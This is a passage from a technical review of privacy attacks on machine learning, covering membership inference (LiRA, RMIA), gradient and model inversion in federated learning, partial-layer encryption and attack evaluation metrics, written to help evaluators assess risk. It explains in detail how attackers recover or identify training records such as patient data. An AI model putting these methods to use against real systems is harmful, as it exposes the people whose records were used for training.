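The 2018 experiments of Nasr and colleagues were an early test of what white-box access adds in federated learning. Training pushes the gradient towards zero on the records it uses, so their attacker computed the target record's gradient and looked for signs of this. In the federated tests, four participants trained together and the attacker combined information from several points in the training. The table shows the accuracy of attackers who only watched, where guessing would give 50%:

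| Data and model | Finished model, queries | Finished model, gradients | Participant during training | Server during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 79.2% |
| Texas hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Purchase-100 | 67.6% | 73.4% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

On the finished models, gradients added 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points to the attack's accuracy. Hidden-layer outputs added at most 0.4 points, so the benefit of white-box access came almost entirely from the gradients. The paper's introduction gives a much lower accuracy for the query-based attack on DenseNet, 54.5%, which would make the gain about 20 points, but the detailed results do not support that figure.

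These gains were also measured against the query-based attacks of the time. Golbari and colleagues report that earlier white-box attacks do worse than the best newer query-based ones when false positives must be very rare. They could not test the 2018 attack because its code was unavailable.

Watching the training helped the server on photographs but not on hospital or shopping records. Nasr and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces each participant's influence on the model. The participants also had fewer records than the finished models were trained on, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

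The server's accuracy on AlexNet depended on the timing of the snapshots. It was 57.4% with five snapshots from the first 25 passes through the data, and 85.1% with five from between passes 100 and 300. The model learns general patterns first and the peculiarities of individual records later. The attacker had five snapshots in every test, so the results do not show how much each additional one improves accuracy.

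An attacking participant's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five, because the attacker sees only the combined result. Both kinds of attacker did better when they interfered with the training. On AlexNet, a participant who raised the model's error on the target records reached 76.3% accuracy, and a server that also isolated its victim reached 92.1%.

### Following a record from round to round

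Access to successive versions of a model can be dangerous even if the attacker never sees the parameters. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who queries the model after each training round and records its error on samples of a person's data. The error should fall further if that person's data are in the training set. The samples need not be the training records themselves, so a hospital could test for a patient whose records are spread across several other hospitals.

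Later attacks combine snapshots with updates. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, distinguishes attacks that analyse the updates from attacks that follow a trend over the rounds. *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) explains that some attacks of the first kind use the differences between gradients in consecutive rounds. According to *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), another method, FedMIA, uses all clients' updates across rounds, not only the target's. The other clients' updates give the attacker a baseline for comparison, but only a server that can read individual updates has them.

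In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven multi-round attacks on ten clients who trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 for up to 100 rounds. With the data spread evenly, the attacks found between 2.2% and 12.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A version of FedMIA did best, but its lead over an attack based on the series of errors alone, which found 10.5%, is within the variation between runs. FedMIA was clearly better by the ranking measure, at 0.82 against 0.65. Whether the additional information seems valuable therefore depends on how the evaluator measures success.

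Uneven data made a much larger difference. As Bai and colleagues gave the clients increasingly different mixtures of classes, the share of members that FedMIA found rose from 12.6% to 76.0%. Part of the increase may come from the attack detecting which classes a client holds. If one client has nearly all the photographs of boats, any given boat photograph probably belongs to that client. Hospitals with different specialities also have uneven data, so a test with evenly divided records could seriously understate their risk.

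The model in these experiments classified only 46% of new images correctly, which suggests heavy overfitting. Its average errors on members and non-members diverged mainly after round 60, so stopping training earlier might have reduced the leak.

### When the attacker sees only labels

At the other extreme, some services return a label without a probability. The attacker can then make small changes to the record and check how often the label stays the same. *AdaMixup* (2025) gives this consistency as

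(1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢ′) = y],

where y is the true label, xᵢ′ is one of N altered copies, ŷ is the predicted label, and the bracket counts 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Models tend to be more consistent on their training data. If 95 of 100 altered copies of a photograph keep the label "boat", that is stronger evidence of membership than if only 60 do.

*Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that withholding probabilities blocks attacks that need them, then presents an attack that works without them. Aerni and colleagues used a label-only attack on a defence that scrambles confidence scores to show that withholding probabilities may also give false reassurance.

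Label-only attacks have been weaker against language models, where the attacker sees only the generated text. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier label-only attacks did little better than guessing, while attacks with access to the model's scores for each token did much better. Newer methods try to estimate the missing information. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes one, PETAL, that uses similarity in meaning in place of each token's probability.

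An outside attacker can gain more from seeing the model's output probabilities instead of only its predicted labels than from seeing its parameters as well. A client in ordinary federated learning already has access to all three.

### Hiding only some of the layers

Mazzone and colleagues studied attackers between these extremes, who see some layers of a model but not others. Homomorphic encryption lets the parties compute with encrypted parameters, but it is slow, so the researchers wanted to protect only the layers that leak most. In one test, training was about four times faster with a single layer encrypted than with the whole model encrypted.

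For membership inference, Mazzone and colleagues applied the 2018 attack to one layer at a time. On Purchase-100, its accuracy was 90.10% from the last layer and 55.12% from the second-to-last. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 64.49% and 50.81%. Combining several layers was not much better than using only the last of them. They describe the MNIST result as a 17.8-fold reduction in leakage, because accuracy fell from 14.49 points above the 50% expected from guessing to 0.81 points above it. The reduction on Purchase-100 was only 7.8-fold by the same measure, but accuracy fell by 35.0 percentage points there, compared with 13.7 on MNIST.

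Mazzone and colleagues set conditions that favoured the attacker. They deliberately used small training sets for some models to make them vulnerable, let the attacker know some of the members, and tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing layers than for predicting the risk to a well-trained model.

Even the comparison between layers may not hold for other models. When Nasr and colleagues attacked AlexNet, they reached 74.6% with the last layer's output and 74.1% with the second-to-last layer's, so hiding the last layer would barely have weakened the attack. AlexNet consists mostly of convolutional layers, while Mazzone and colleagues' networks for Purchase-100 and MNIST have only fully connected layers, but neither study tested whether this explains the difference.

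For model inversion and gradient inversion, the first layer matters most. The methods that Mazzone and colleagues considered, including those of Hitaj and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues, all require the derivative of the error with respect to the input x,

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂l₁)(∂l₁/∂x),

where l₁ is the first layer's output. Without the first layer's parameters, the attacker cannot calculate the second factor. Hiding that layer therefore blocks these methods as designed. Mazzone and colleagues did not test this experimentally, and they decline to claim that it would stop every inversion attack.

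An attacker who can query the complete model may be able to get around the missing layer. For a patient record with 20 variables, the attacker could query the model with the original record and 20 copies, each with a different value slightly changed, and estimate the derivatives of the prediction from the differences. These estimates would let the attacker search for a typical member of a class, but not match a client's gradient.

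Property inference showed no stable pattern. Mazzone and colleagues trained the same gender classifier four times and tried to infer whether batches of photographs showed Black people. The attack using the first fully connected layer was 53% accurate in one run and almost 100% in another. No layer was consistently safe or consistently the most revealing. On handwritten letters, an attempt to tell upper case from lower case did little better than guessing, whichever layers it used. A developer therefore has no good basis for choosing which layer to hide as a defence against this kind of attack.

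Limiting the attacker to early rounds also weakens some attacks more than others. On MNIST, membership inference did not clearly beat guessing until the 90th pass through the data. Model inversion produced recognisable faces after a few passes, and property inference worked from early in training.

### Why hiding layers gives no formal guarantee

Encryption can guarantee that nobody without the key reads the hidden parameters, but it does not limit what the exposed layers or the model's predictions reveal about the training data. If the last layer is secret but users can still see class probabilities, they can run the same query-based membership attacks as before.

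Intermediate results may reveal even a hidden layer's weights and biases. In the protocol of Mazzone and colleagues, the parties decrypt a hidden layer's result before passing it to an exposed layer. If the first layer is hidden, a client that supplies an input x sees xw + b, where w and b are the layer's secret weights and biases. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 785 suitably chosen inputs would be enough to solve for w and b, provided the weights stayed the same.

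Sharing only part of each update has a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues had two of the ten clients send only some of the entries in their updates. The best attack found 20.1% of members on average, compared with 12.4% without the defence, although results varied widely between runs.

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from everything the guarantee covers, whichever layers the attacker can see. A consortium can also use encryption, but if it relies only on hiding layers, it has to test how much its own model still exposes to each type of attack.

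## How closely the attacker's own data must match the training data

A model may be confident about a patient's record because it trained on that record or because the case is easy. To tell these apart, a membership attacker has to estimate how confident a model would be if it had not trained on the record. Attackers usually do this by training shadow models, which requires data resembling the original training set.

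Attackers who reconstruct records also need auxiliary data because many different records may fit the same update or parameters about equally well. An attacker who knows what the client's data usually look like can discard the implausible ones.

### How LiRA judges a single record

The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares shadow models that trained on the target record with shadow models that did not. The attacker proceeds as follows:

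1. Train many shadow models on random halves of the available data, so that about half of the models include the target record.
2. Ask each shadow model for the probability p it gives the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Query the target model, convert its answer in the same way and calculate how likely that value is under each distribution.

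The conversion matters because the probabilities bunch up just below 100%. A model that is 99.9% confident expects a tenth as many errors as one that is 99% confident, and the converted values, 6.9 and 4.6, show this difference clearly. They also tend to follow a bell curve more closely. The attacker's evidence is the ratio of the two likelihoods,

Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²),

where N is the normal density, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models that trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for models that did not. A ratio well above 1 suggests membership.

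In this invented example, the target model gives both patients' correct outcomes a probability of 98%, which converts to about 3.9:

| Patient | Models with the record | Models without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual case | Mean 4.0, standard deviation 1.0 | Mean 1.0, standard deviation 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary case | Mean 4.2, standard deviation 1.0 | Mean 3.8, standard deviation 1.0 | 0.96 |

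The same confidence is good evidence of membership for the unusual patient and no evidence at all for the ordinary one.

The calculation also shows how poor auxiliary data can mislead the attacker. If the attacker's data contain few patients like the ordinary patient, shadow models that did not train on this patient's record will predict it poorly. Suppose their values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The ratio then rises from 0.96 to about 9, and the attacker concludes that the consortium trained on a record it may never have used.

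An "offline" version of LiRA needs less computation because it uses only models that did not train on the record. It flags the record as training data if the target model's confidence is improbably high compared with theirs. This version depends entirely on how well those models represent a target model that did not train on the record.

### How RMIA manages with fewer models

LiRA fits two normal distributions for each record, so it needs two means and two standard deviations. With eight shadow models, each distribution is fitted to about four values, too few to estimate a standard deviation well. RMIA, which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri introduced in 2023, needs only one average per record from the shadow models and otherwise relies on comparing the target record with many others.

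For a record x, the attacker divides the target model's probability for the correct label by the average probability from the shadow models:

r(x) = p_target(x) / p̄_shadow(x).

The attacker calculates the same quantity, r(z), for many other records z from the population. The score is the share of these records for which r(x) / r(z) is at least γ, a constant the attacker chooses. For example, if the target model assigns a probability of 98% to a patient's outcome and the shadow models assign it 70% on average, r(x) is 1.4. If γ is 1 and 950 of 1,000 other patients have an r of 1.4 or less, the score is 0.95.

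Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, compared the two attacks on models that classify scientific papers using their content and their citations. The table shows the share of members each attack found at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Citation network | LiRA, 8 models | RMIA, 8 models | LiRA, 128 models | RMIA, 128 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
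| Cora | 8.2% | 15.6% | 35.5% | 19.8% |
| Citeseer | 15.7% | 20.0% | 47.5% | 24.0% |
| PubMed | 1.2% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

RMIA did better than LiRA with few shadow models. On the two smaller networks, LiRA gained far more from additional shadow models and ended well ahead. An evaluation with eight shadow models could therefore understate what an attacker who trains more of them would learn with LiRA.

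Lassila and colleagues also proved that RMIA's comparison with other records is unnecessary when γ is 1. Their attack, BASE, ranks the target records by r(x) alone and always gives the same ranking as RMIA with γ set to 1. BASE is in effect a practical estimate of the score that Sablayrolles and colleagues derived in 2019. It uses shadow models to estimate the typical error on a record. The attacker no longer needs the additional queries, but still needs suitable data to train the shadow models.

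### Removing the attacker's knowledge piece by piece

Shadow models can be poor imitations because the attacker used the wrong data or because the attacker trained them differently. Golbari and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake on CINIC-10 with 256 shadow models. They attacked image classifiers that had each trained on 25,000 photographs, and removed three pieces of the attacker's knowledge, first separately and then together:

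- Training settings: the attacker guessed a batch size of 200 instead of 100, a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and 100 passes through the data instead of 400. The attacker also applied ten times as much weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.
- The kind of data: the attacker's pool of candidates contained 30,000 photographs like the training data and 20,000 from another collection, and the shadow models trained on random halves of this mixture.
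- The share of members: the attacker assumed that half of the pool were members, but the pool contained 80,000 photographs and only 25,000 of them were.

The table gives the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Attack R is a simpler method that counts how many shadow models are less confident about the record than the target model. Golbari and colleagues' own white-box attack needs no shadow models.

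| What the attacker lacks | LiRA | Attack R | RMIA | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 4.62% | 0.24% | 3.67% |
| Training settings | 5.81% | 1.62% | 0.92% | 3.67% |
| Data of one kind | 3.73% | 3.27% | 0.28% | 3.28% |
| Share of members | 5.70% | 2.42% | 0.34% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 0.31% | 0.15% | 5.32% |

Using the wrong kind of data cut LiRA's success by half, and each of the other mistakes reduced it by about a quarter. If the three effects multiplied, LiRA would find 2.1% of members when the attacker made all three mistakes, close to the 2.27% it actually found. An attacker who corrects one mistake can therefore expect a proportional gain even if the others remain. Even in the worst case, the rate at which LiRA correctly identified members was more than 200 times the rate at which it misidentified non-members as members.

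Attack R suffered most from the wrong training settings, so the knowledge that matters most differs between methods. The RMIA column is hard to interpret because RMIA did better with the wrong settings than with the right ones, and even with full knowledge it found far fewer members than LiRA. Golbari and colleagues explain that they followed another paper's training set-up and that RMIA performed poorly when the configuration differed even slightly from the one its designers used. The low figures partly reflect that mismatch, so they are not evidence that RMIA is less affected by missing knowledge.

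The white-box attack seems to improve only because a false positive rate of 0.01% allows five false positives among 55,000 non-members, compared with two among 25,000.

The mixed pool also gives the attacker a hint. Of its 30,000 photographs of the right kind, 25,000 were members, so an attacker who could recognise only the kind would still pick a member five times out of six. Relying on this hint would produce thousands of false alarms, so it cannot explain the results in the table. But it could inflate measures that average over all error rates, so a tester should avoid it by including more non-members of the right kind.

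### Training the wrong kind of model

In the CINIC-10 experiment, the attacker always knew the target model's architecture. Lassila and colleagues tested an attacker who lacked that knowledge but still had data from the same dataset. Their target was a graph convolutional network trained on 35% of the papers in Cora, a citation network. This type of model averages information from each paper's neighbours. The attacker trained eight graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, each on a random half of the papers. The attacker also used a different optimiser.

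Every attack became at least ten percentage points worse at ranking members above non-members. LiRA lost 20 points, and at low false positive rates it did worse than the simple classifiers it normally beats. RMIA and BASE were less affected. The offline version of BASE, using only four shadow models, found the most members at low false positive rates.

One explanation for this is that LiRA relies on the exact position and width of two distributions estimated from the shadow models, and both change with the architecture. RMIA and BASE take only a single average from the shadow models, which leaves less room for error. However, the attacker still had access to the whole citation network, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who has to find similar papers elsewhere.

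These results weaken one common reassurance, that an outsider cannot attack a model without knowing how the developer trained it.

### When the attacker has never seen the class

The mismatch is more severe when the attacker has no examples of the kind of record in question. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) had in mind auditors who want to know whether a developer trained a model on images of child sexual abuse but cannot legally collect such images to train shadow models. A heart clinic has the same problem if it wants to find out which cancer patients' records another hospital contributed.

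In one experiment, the attacker's data left out one class at a time, and the attack was tested only on that class. The target model had trained on every class. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, offline LiRA with 16 shadow models identified an average of 1.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for guessing.

A classifier trained without any examples of a class gives that class a probability close to zero. Suppose the shadow models lack a photograph's class and give its correct label a probability of 1%, which is −4.6 on the logit scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The target model was not trained on this photograph, but it was trained on others of the same class and gives the label 80%, or 1.4. This is six standard deviations above the shadow models' average, so LiRA wrongly flags the photograph as a member. It would flag most other non-members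 of the class for the same reason. RMIA often did even worse, although the researchers let it use records from the missing class for its comparisons.

An older method, quantile regression, recovered part of the loss. The attacker trains one model to look at a record and predict how confident the target would be if the record were not a member. More precisely, it predicts a threshold s̃ that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. Its training penalises an error by

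0.99 × (s − s̃) if the actual score s is above the threshold, and 0.01 × (s̃ − s) if it is below.

Training penalizes a threshold that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the threshold up to the right level. For stability, Thaker and colleagues trained the model to predict a normal distribution for each record and took the threshold from that. The method does not need to solve the target's classification task. It can learn, for example, that blurred pictures usually get low scores, and apply this to classes it has never seen.

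Quantile regression found 3.8% of members on average in the missing groups of CIFAR-100, and in one group it found 11 times as many as the shadow-model attacks. It found up to six times as many members as RMIA when the target was GPT-2 adapted to sort messages by topic, and up to twice as many on Texas hospital records. Its advantage on CINIC-10 was small.

On ImageNet, an attacker using quantile regression found 3.9% of members with ten photographs per class and 9.0% with about 400, so about 40 times as much data only slightly more than doubled the share found. For classes missing from the attacker's data, the attacker found about 3.8% of members, whether 100 or 900 of the 1,000 classes were missing.

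These numbers measure how well an attack ranks records within the missing class, because the researchers counted false positives on that class. A real attacker has no non-members of the class to set the threshold with. Thaker and colleagues prove that the learned threshold keeps to the intended false positive rate if a linear function of the features it uses can describe the difference between the two sets of data. In a rough check, they found that the linear function fit best on ImageNet and worst on CINIC-10, which agrees with where the attack worked best. The theorem does not guarantee that the attack will find many members. For CIFAR-100, a false positive rate of 1% is only about five photographs per group, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one group.

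### Luck in the choice of shadow data

Two experiments can give different results even when the attacker's data matches the training data equally well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ran one attack three times on CIFAR-10 with the same auxiliary data and different random seeds. At a false positive rate of 10%, the three runs identified substantially different sets of members, and the sets identified by different attacks overlapped even less.

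Wang and colleagues combined several attacks, each run several times, and found about five times as many members as the best single attack did at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker with limited data may therefore gain more by training several versions of an attack than by searching for better data. Because one unlucky set of shadow models can make a vulnerable model look protected, evaluators should also repeat each test in which the attacker's data don't match the training data.

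### What replaces similar data

The white-box attack of Golbari and colleagues uses a pool that contains training records instead of similar data. In another test on CIFAR-10, they varied how much of the training set the pool contained, again without giving the attacker the other three kinds of knowledge. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 6.8% of members when the pool contained the whole training set. When the pool contained a tenth of it, the attack found 3.0%, the same as LiRA.

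The advantage over LiRA therefore depends on having many of the actual training records, which is a more demanding requirement than having similar ones.

### What a prior adds to a reconstruction

Researchers call what an attacker knows about the data before seeing the update a prior. In attacks that match gradients, *GUIDE* expresses its role with a second term in the search:

X̂ = arg min D(∇′, ∇) + R(X′),

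where D measures the difference between the update ∇′ that the candidate data X′ would produce and the client's actual update ∇, and R penalises candidates that look implausible. Everything the client revealed enters through D. The attacker could have known everything in R without joining the system.

A generator strengthens the prior by restricting the search to images it can produce. If the server trained the generator on portraits, every reconstruction will look like a face, even one from an update that contains almost no information. Such a generator cannot reconstruct a client's chest scans, however long the search runs.

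In experiments by Du and colleagues on four CIFAR-10 images, searching through a generator worked less well than adjusting the pixels directly when the update came from one local step, but better when it came from eight. The generator probably hurts when the update is precise because it restricts which images the search can produce, and helps when the update is vague because it supplies information about typical images that the update lacks. After eight steps, however, the generator improved the score without recovering the picture.

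*GUIDE* uses auxiliary images to correct errors in the attack's reconstructions. The server computes an update from these images, as a client would, and attacks that update. This gives it pairs of noisy reconstructions and originals. It trains a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into images step by step, to convert such reconstructions into the originals, and then uses this model while attacking the real client. The auxiliary images need not include any of the client's, but they have to represent the same kind of data.

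The method improved reconstructions by up to 46% on DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. Such a measure cannot distinguish detail recovered from the update from detail added by the denoising model. A denoising model could draw sharp hands on the clock that Du and colleagues reconstructed only in outline, but the time would be invented if the update did not determine the hands' position. On a medical scan, the model might invent a tumour or replace a real one with healthy tissue.

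An evaluator can test how much of a reconstruction's resemblance to the victim's image comes from the prior by giving the attack an update from a different client. If the result resembles the victim's image nearly as much as before, most of the resemblance came from the prior. The evaluator can also check whether each reconstruction is closer to its own original than to other images of the same kind.

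The probe that Valadi and colleagues designed starts the search from images that already contain part of the client's real image, which helps far more than any realistic prior would. Even from these starting points, the gradient gave almost no direction for detectors in training mode. Gradient matching would therefore add little for an attacker whose prior had brought them part of the way to the real image, and most of the detail in a convincing reconstruction would probably come from the prior.

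### Reconstruction without a prior

In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker without a prior can reconstruct from a trained network. They analysed an attack by Haim and colleagues that uses the same relation as Golbari and colleagues' white-box attack: after long training, the parameters roughly equal a weighted sum of gradients from the training records. Golbari and colleagues look for the weights in this sum using records they already have, while Haim and colleagues search for the records and the weights together.

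That search has infinitely many solutions. In a two-layer network of the kind studied, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given record, and among records that activate the same neurons, the gradient changes in proportion to the input. If three patients aged 50, 60 and 70 activate the same neurons and the model puts them in the same class, the 60-year-old with a weight of 1 in the sum contributes exactly as much as the other two with weights of one half each. The attacker therefore can't tell whether the hospital had one patient or two, and may merge two real patients into one who never existed.

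The false solutions can be arbitrarily far from the truth if the training data leave some direction unused. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, a corner pixel may be black in every image. The network learns to ignore that pixel, so a false image with an extremely bright corner fits the parameters as well as the real one. Any dataset with fewer records than values per record leaves such directions unused. This is usually true of small sets of photographs but not of a table with 20 variables and 1,000 patients, so this part of the theory is less reassuring for hospitals with ordinary tables.

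Refael and colleagues also proved that false solutions can lie farther away as the network nears the ideal end point of training. They conclude that longer training can make this attack less reliable, contrary to the usual expectation that a network reveals more the longer it fits its data.

The first test of the theory used a network trained on 500 artificial records with 784 values each, all at a distance of 1 from the origin. The attack was run from starting points at various distances from the origin. Every run satisfied the attacker's equations about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. The second test shifted all the pixel values of CIFAR photographs, which normally run from 0 to 1, without telling the attacker. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images. After a shift of 5, they showed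 nothing recognisable, and many looked like averages of several photographs.

The experiment shows that the attack depends on its starting point. However, the runs on artificial records ended with a mismatch of 330 to 332, while the exact false solutions in the theory have a mismatch of zero, so the searches may have stopped for reasons other than the ones in the proof.

The prior that the attacker lacks in these tests is also very basic. Anyone who attacks an image model knows the range of pixel values, and the server in *No More Guessing* could use the range of each feature in a table. Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might infer the shift from the model. In federated learning, every client would have to apply the same shift, so at best it would be secret only from the server.

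An attacker does not always need data that resembles the training data. When a client sends the gradient for a single patient in logistic regression, the server can calculate the patient's record without a prior by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. The attack in *DAGER* needs only the model's public vocabulary to recover text exactly. A prior helps most when several possible inputs fit the update, so in these two cases an evaluator who removes the attacker's auxiliary data removes very little of the risk.

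### Who has matching data

In a consortium, another member is often the best source of matching data because its records have the same variables, coded in the same way, and often come from the same region. The server operator may have to search for substitutes.

| Attacker | Likely auxiliary data | Training settings | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another hospital | Its own patients | Known | Diseases it does not treat |
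| Server operator | A test set, or public data | Usually known | Local differences between hospitals |
| Outside user | Public or purchased data | Often unknown | Most clinical details |
| Owner of a suspected source | The records in question | Often unknown | Comparable records that nobody used |

A server operator may already have data that matches the training data. If the operator keeps labelled patient records to check the model's accuracy, it has the data a shadow-model attack requires. The server can also get matching data by colluding with a client, as the NIST genomics challenge assumes.

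*Simple Yet Effective* shows that when several organisations adapt a language model together, one client can extract personal details that appear only in other clients' texts. The attacker has access to the shared model and to its own legal texts. It takes passages that precede names, addresses or birthdays in those texts and prompts the model to continue them. The model may then complete a familiar phrase with a detail learned from another client's texts. At best, the attack extracted more than half of the personal details that only the other clients held.

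The attacker's documents had to introduce personal details in words similar to the victim's, but did not have to describe the same people. Law firms that use standard forms are likely to meet this requirement, which is much weaker than knowing part of the victim's text. A stranger could imitate the forms, but would have to guess which phrases the clients use. The attacker still has to work out which of the model's answers are real and whom they concern, so the share extracted overstates what the attacker can immediately use.

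Membership attacks need a closer match, and clients' data are often uneven. Two general hospitals in neighbouring towns could probably train good shadow models for each other's patients. A children's hospital attacking a cardiac centre would have no data on elderly heart patients, so it would face the problem of the unseen class. But Bai and colleagues found that uneven data made clients more exposed to an attacker who watches the updates, so specialisation can protect a hospital from its partners' shadow models while exposing it more to the server.

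### Public data, data brokers and generative models

Public datasets suit some tasks, such as face recognition, very well. Public medical datasets, however, may come from different scanners, decades or populations than the training data. The experiments on CINIC-10 show that mixing in images from another dataset can halve LiRA's success.

Data brokers, which collect and sell information about people, can supply both a sample of similar people for training shadow models and details about the target. Shopping or credit records might work reasonably well as shadow training data for a model that predicts purchases or defaults. A membership attacker also needs the target's record before testing it, and a broker may know the person's age, address and spending. Neither kind of data is likely to include the blood-test results that a hospital's model uses. Buying suitable data might therefore be easy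 for an attack on a retailer but nearly impossible for one on a laboratory.

Generative models have made it less necessary for attackers to collect some of this data themselves. An attacker who once had to gather thousands of portraits to train a generator can now download one that already produces realistic faces. The attack still relies on similar data, but someone else has collected it. This makes level 2 in Du and colleagues' ranking, knowledge of the data's distribution, easier to satisfy for everyday photographs than for specialised scans.

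Synthetic records are less certain to help with membership inference than with reconstruction. A reconstruction attack benefits if the generator can produce plausible images, but LiRA needs shadow models that predict each record about as well as a target model that was not trained on it. If the generator produces mostly typical patients, the shadow models would be trained on few unusual ones, who are often the most exposed. They would then predict unusual patients' records worse than they should, and the attacker would wrongly label too many of those patients as members. A consortium member could check for this by testing the synthetic records against its own patients, but an outsider would have nothing to test them against.

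## What counts as a successful attack

A membership attack such as LiRA gives each record a score, and the attacker flags every record that scores above a threshold. By lowering the threshold, the attacker finds more members (records that were in the training data) but also flags more records that weren't. Calling such an attack successful therefore requires assumptions about how many false alarms the attacker can accept and how common members are among the records tested.

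### Why average accuracy misleads

Early papers usually reported how often an attack was right on equal numbers of members and non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which introduced LiRA, compares two hypothetical attacks to show what this measure misses. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

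Real attacks show the same problem. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that labeled 92% of new images correctly, the simple attack that flags images with a low error as members was 60% accurate. But only 48% of the images in the lowest 1% by error were members, even though the attack ranks these as the most likely members. All the images in the highest 1% were non-members. The attack could therefore identify some non-members but not members, because easy images get a low error whether or not the model trained on them.

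Carlini and colleagues also reject the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50%. At that rate, an attacker testing 100,000 people outside the training data would wrongly flag at least 50,000 of them. They recommend fixing the FPR at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and reporting the TPR there, along with the full curve of TPR against FPR on a logarithmic scale. This changes which attacks look strong on CIFAR-10:

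| Attack | Average accuracy | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Error below a threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about unusual records, so its average accuracy is poor even though it finds more members than most of the other attacks.

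The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about the attacker's knowledge. When Carlini and colleagues trained the shadow models on photographs from a different source than the target's, LiRA found fewer members at low false positive rates, but its AUC rose, which they could not explain. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that poorly matched data help the attacker.

The choice of a single low FPR is still somewhat arbitrary. The attack of Sablayrolles and colleagues does slightly better than that of Long and colleagues at an FPR of 0.001%, but not at 0.1%. *LeakBoost* (2026) therefore adds a partial AUC, which covers only the low-FPR part of the curve and should be more stable than one point on it.

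### How common members are

The TPR and FPR describe the attack, but an attacker who has just flagged a patient wants to know how likely it is that the flag is right. That is the PPV, which also depends on the share of members among the people tested. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 2.723% and an FPR of 0.1%, and the attacker tests 100,000 people:

| Share of members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | PPV |
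|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,362 | 50 | 96% |
| 10% | 272 | 90 | 75% |
| 1% | 27 | 99 | 22% |

When the attack flags someone, the odds that they are a member are multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is about 27 here. Even odds become 27 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 27 to 99, so the flagged person is still probably not a member.

Carlini and colleagues prefer the two rates to the PPV because evaluators often do not know the share of members. This is a good reason to report the rates, but the share still matters because a tiny FPR may be far too high when members are rare. With 1% members, the attack above would need an FPR of about 0.0014%, or one false alarm per 69,000 non-members, to reach a PPV of 95%. An experiment with 25,000 non-members cannot measure a rate that low for a single model.

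### LiRA against better-trained models

The rates in this example come from *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested LiRA against models that a careful developer might release. For each kind of model, they trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the same dataset. Each network served once as the target, with the other 255 as the attacker's shadow models.

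On CIFAR-10, the baseline targets followed the original LiRA experiments. The regularised targets trained on more heavily altered photographs, with a stronger penalty on large parameters and with some neurons randomly switched off at each step. The third kind also used transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The loss ratio in the table is the model's average error on new images divided by its average error on training images.

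| Target | Accuracy on new images | Loss ratio | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Regularised, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The transfer-learning targets also had a different architecture. In a separate test, transfer learning with the original architecture gave a TPR of 0.8%, so the change of architecture explains little of the reduction.

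The baseline target models correctly classified 99.9% of their training images, only six percentage points more than for new images. This gap is below the ten-point limit that Jebreel and colleagues use in their review to rule out overfitting. But the models' average error was 71 times as high on new images, which means they were far more confident about the images they had trained on. Carlini and colleagues likewise found that some models were 100 times as vulnerable as others with the same accuracy gap.

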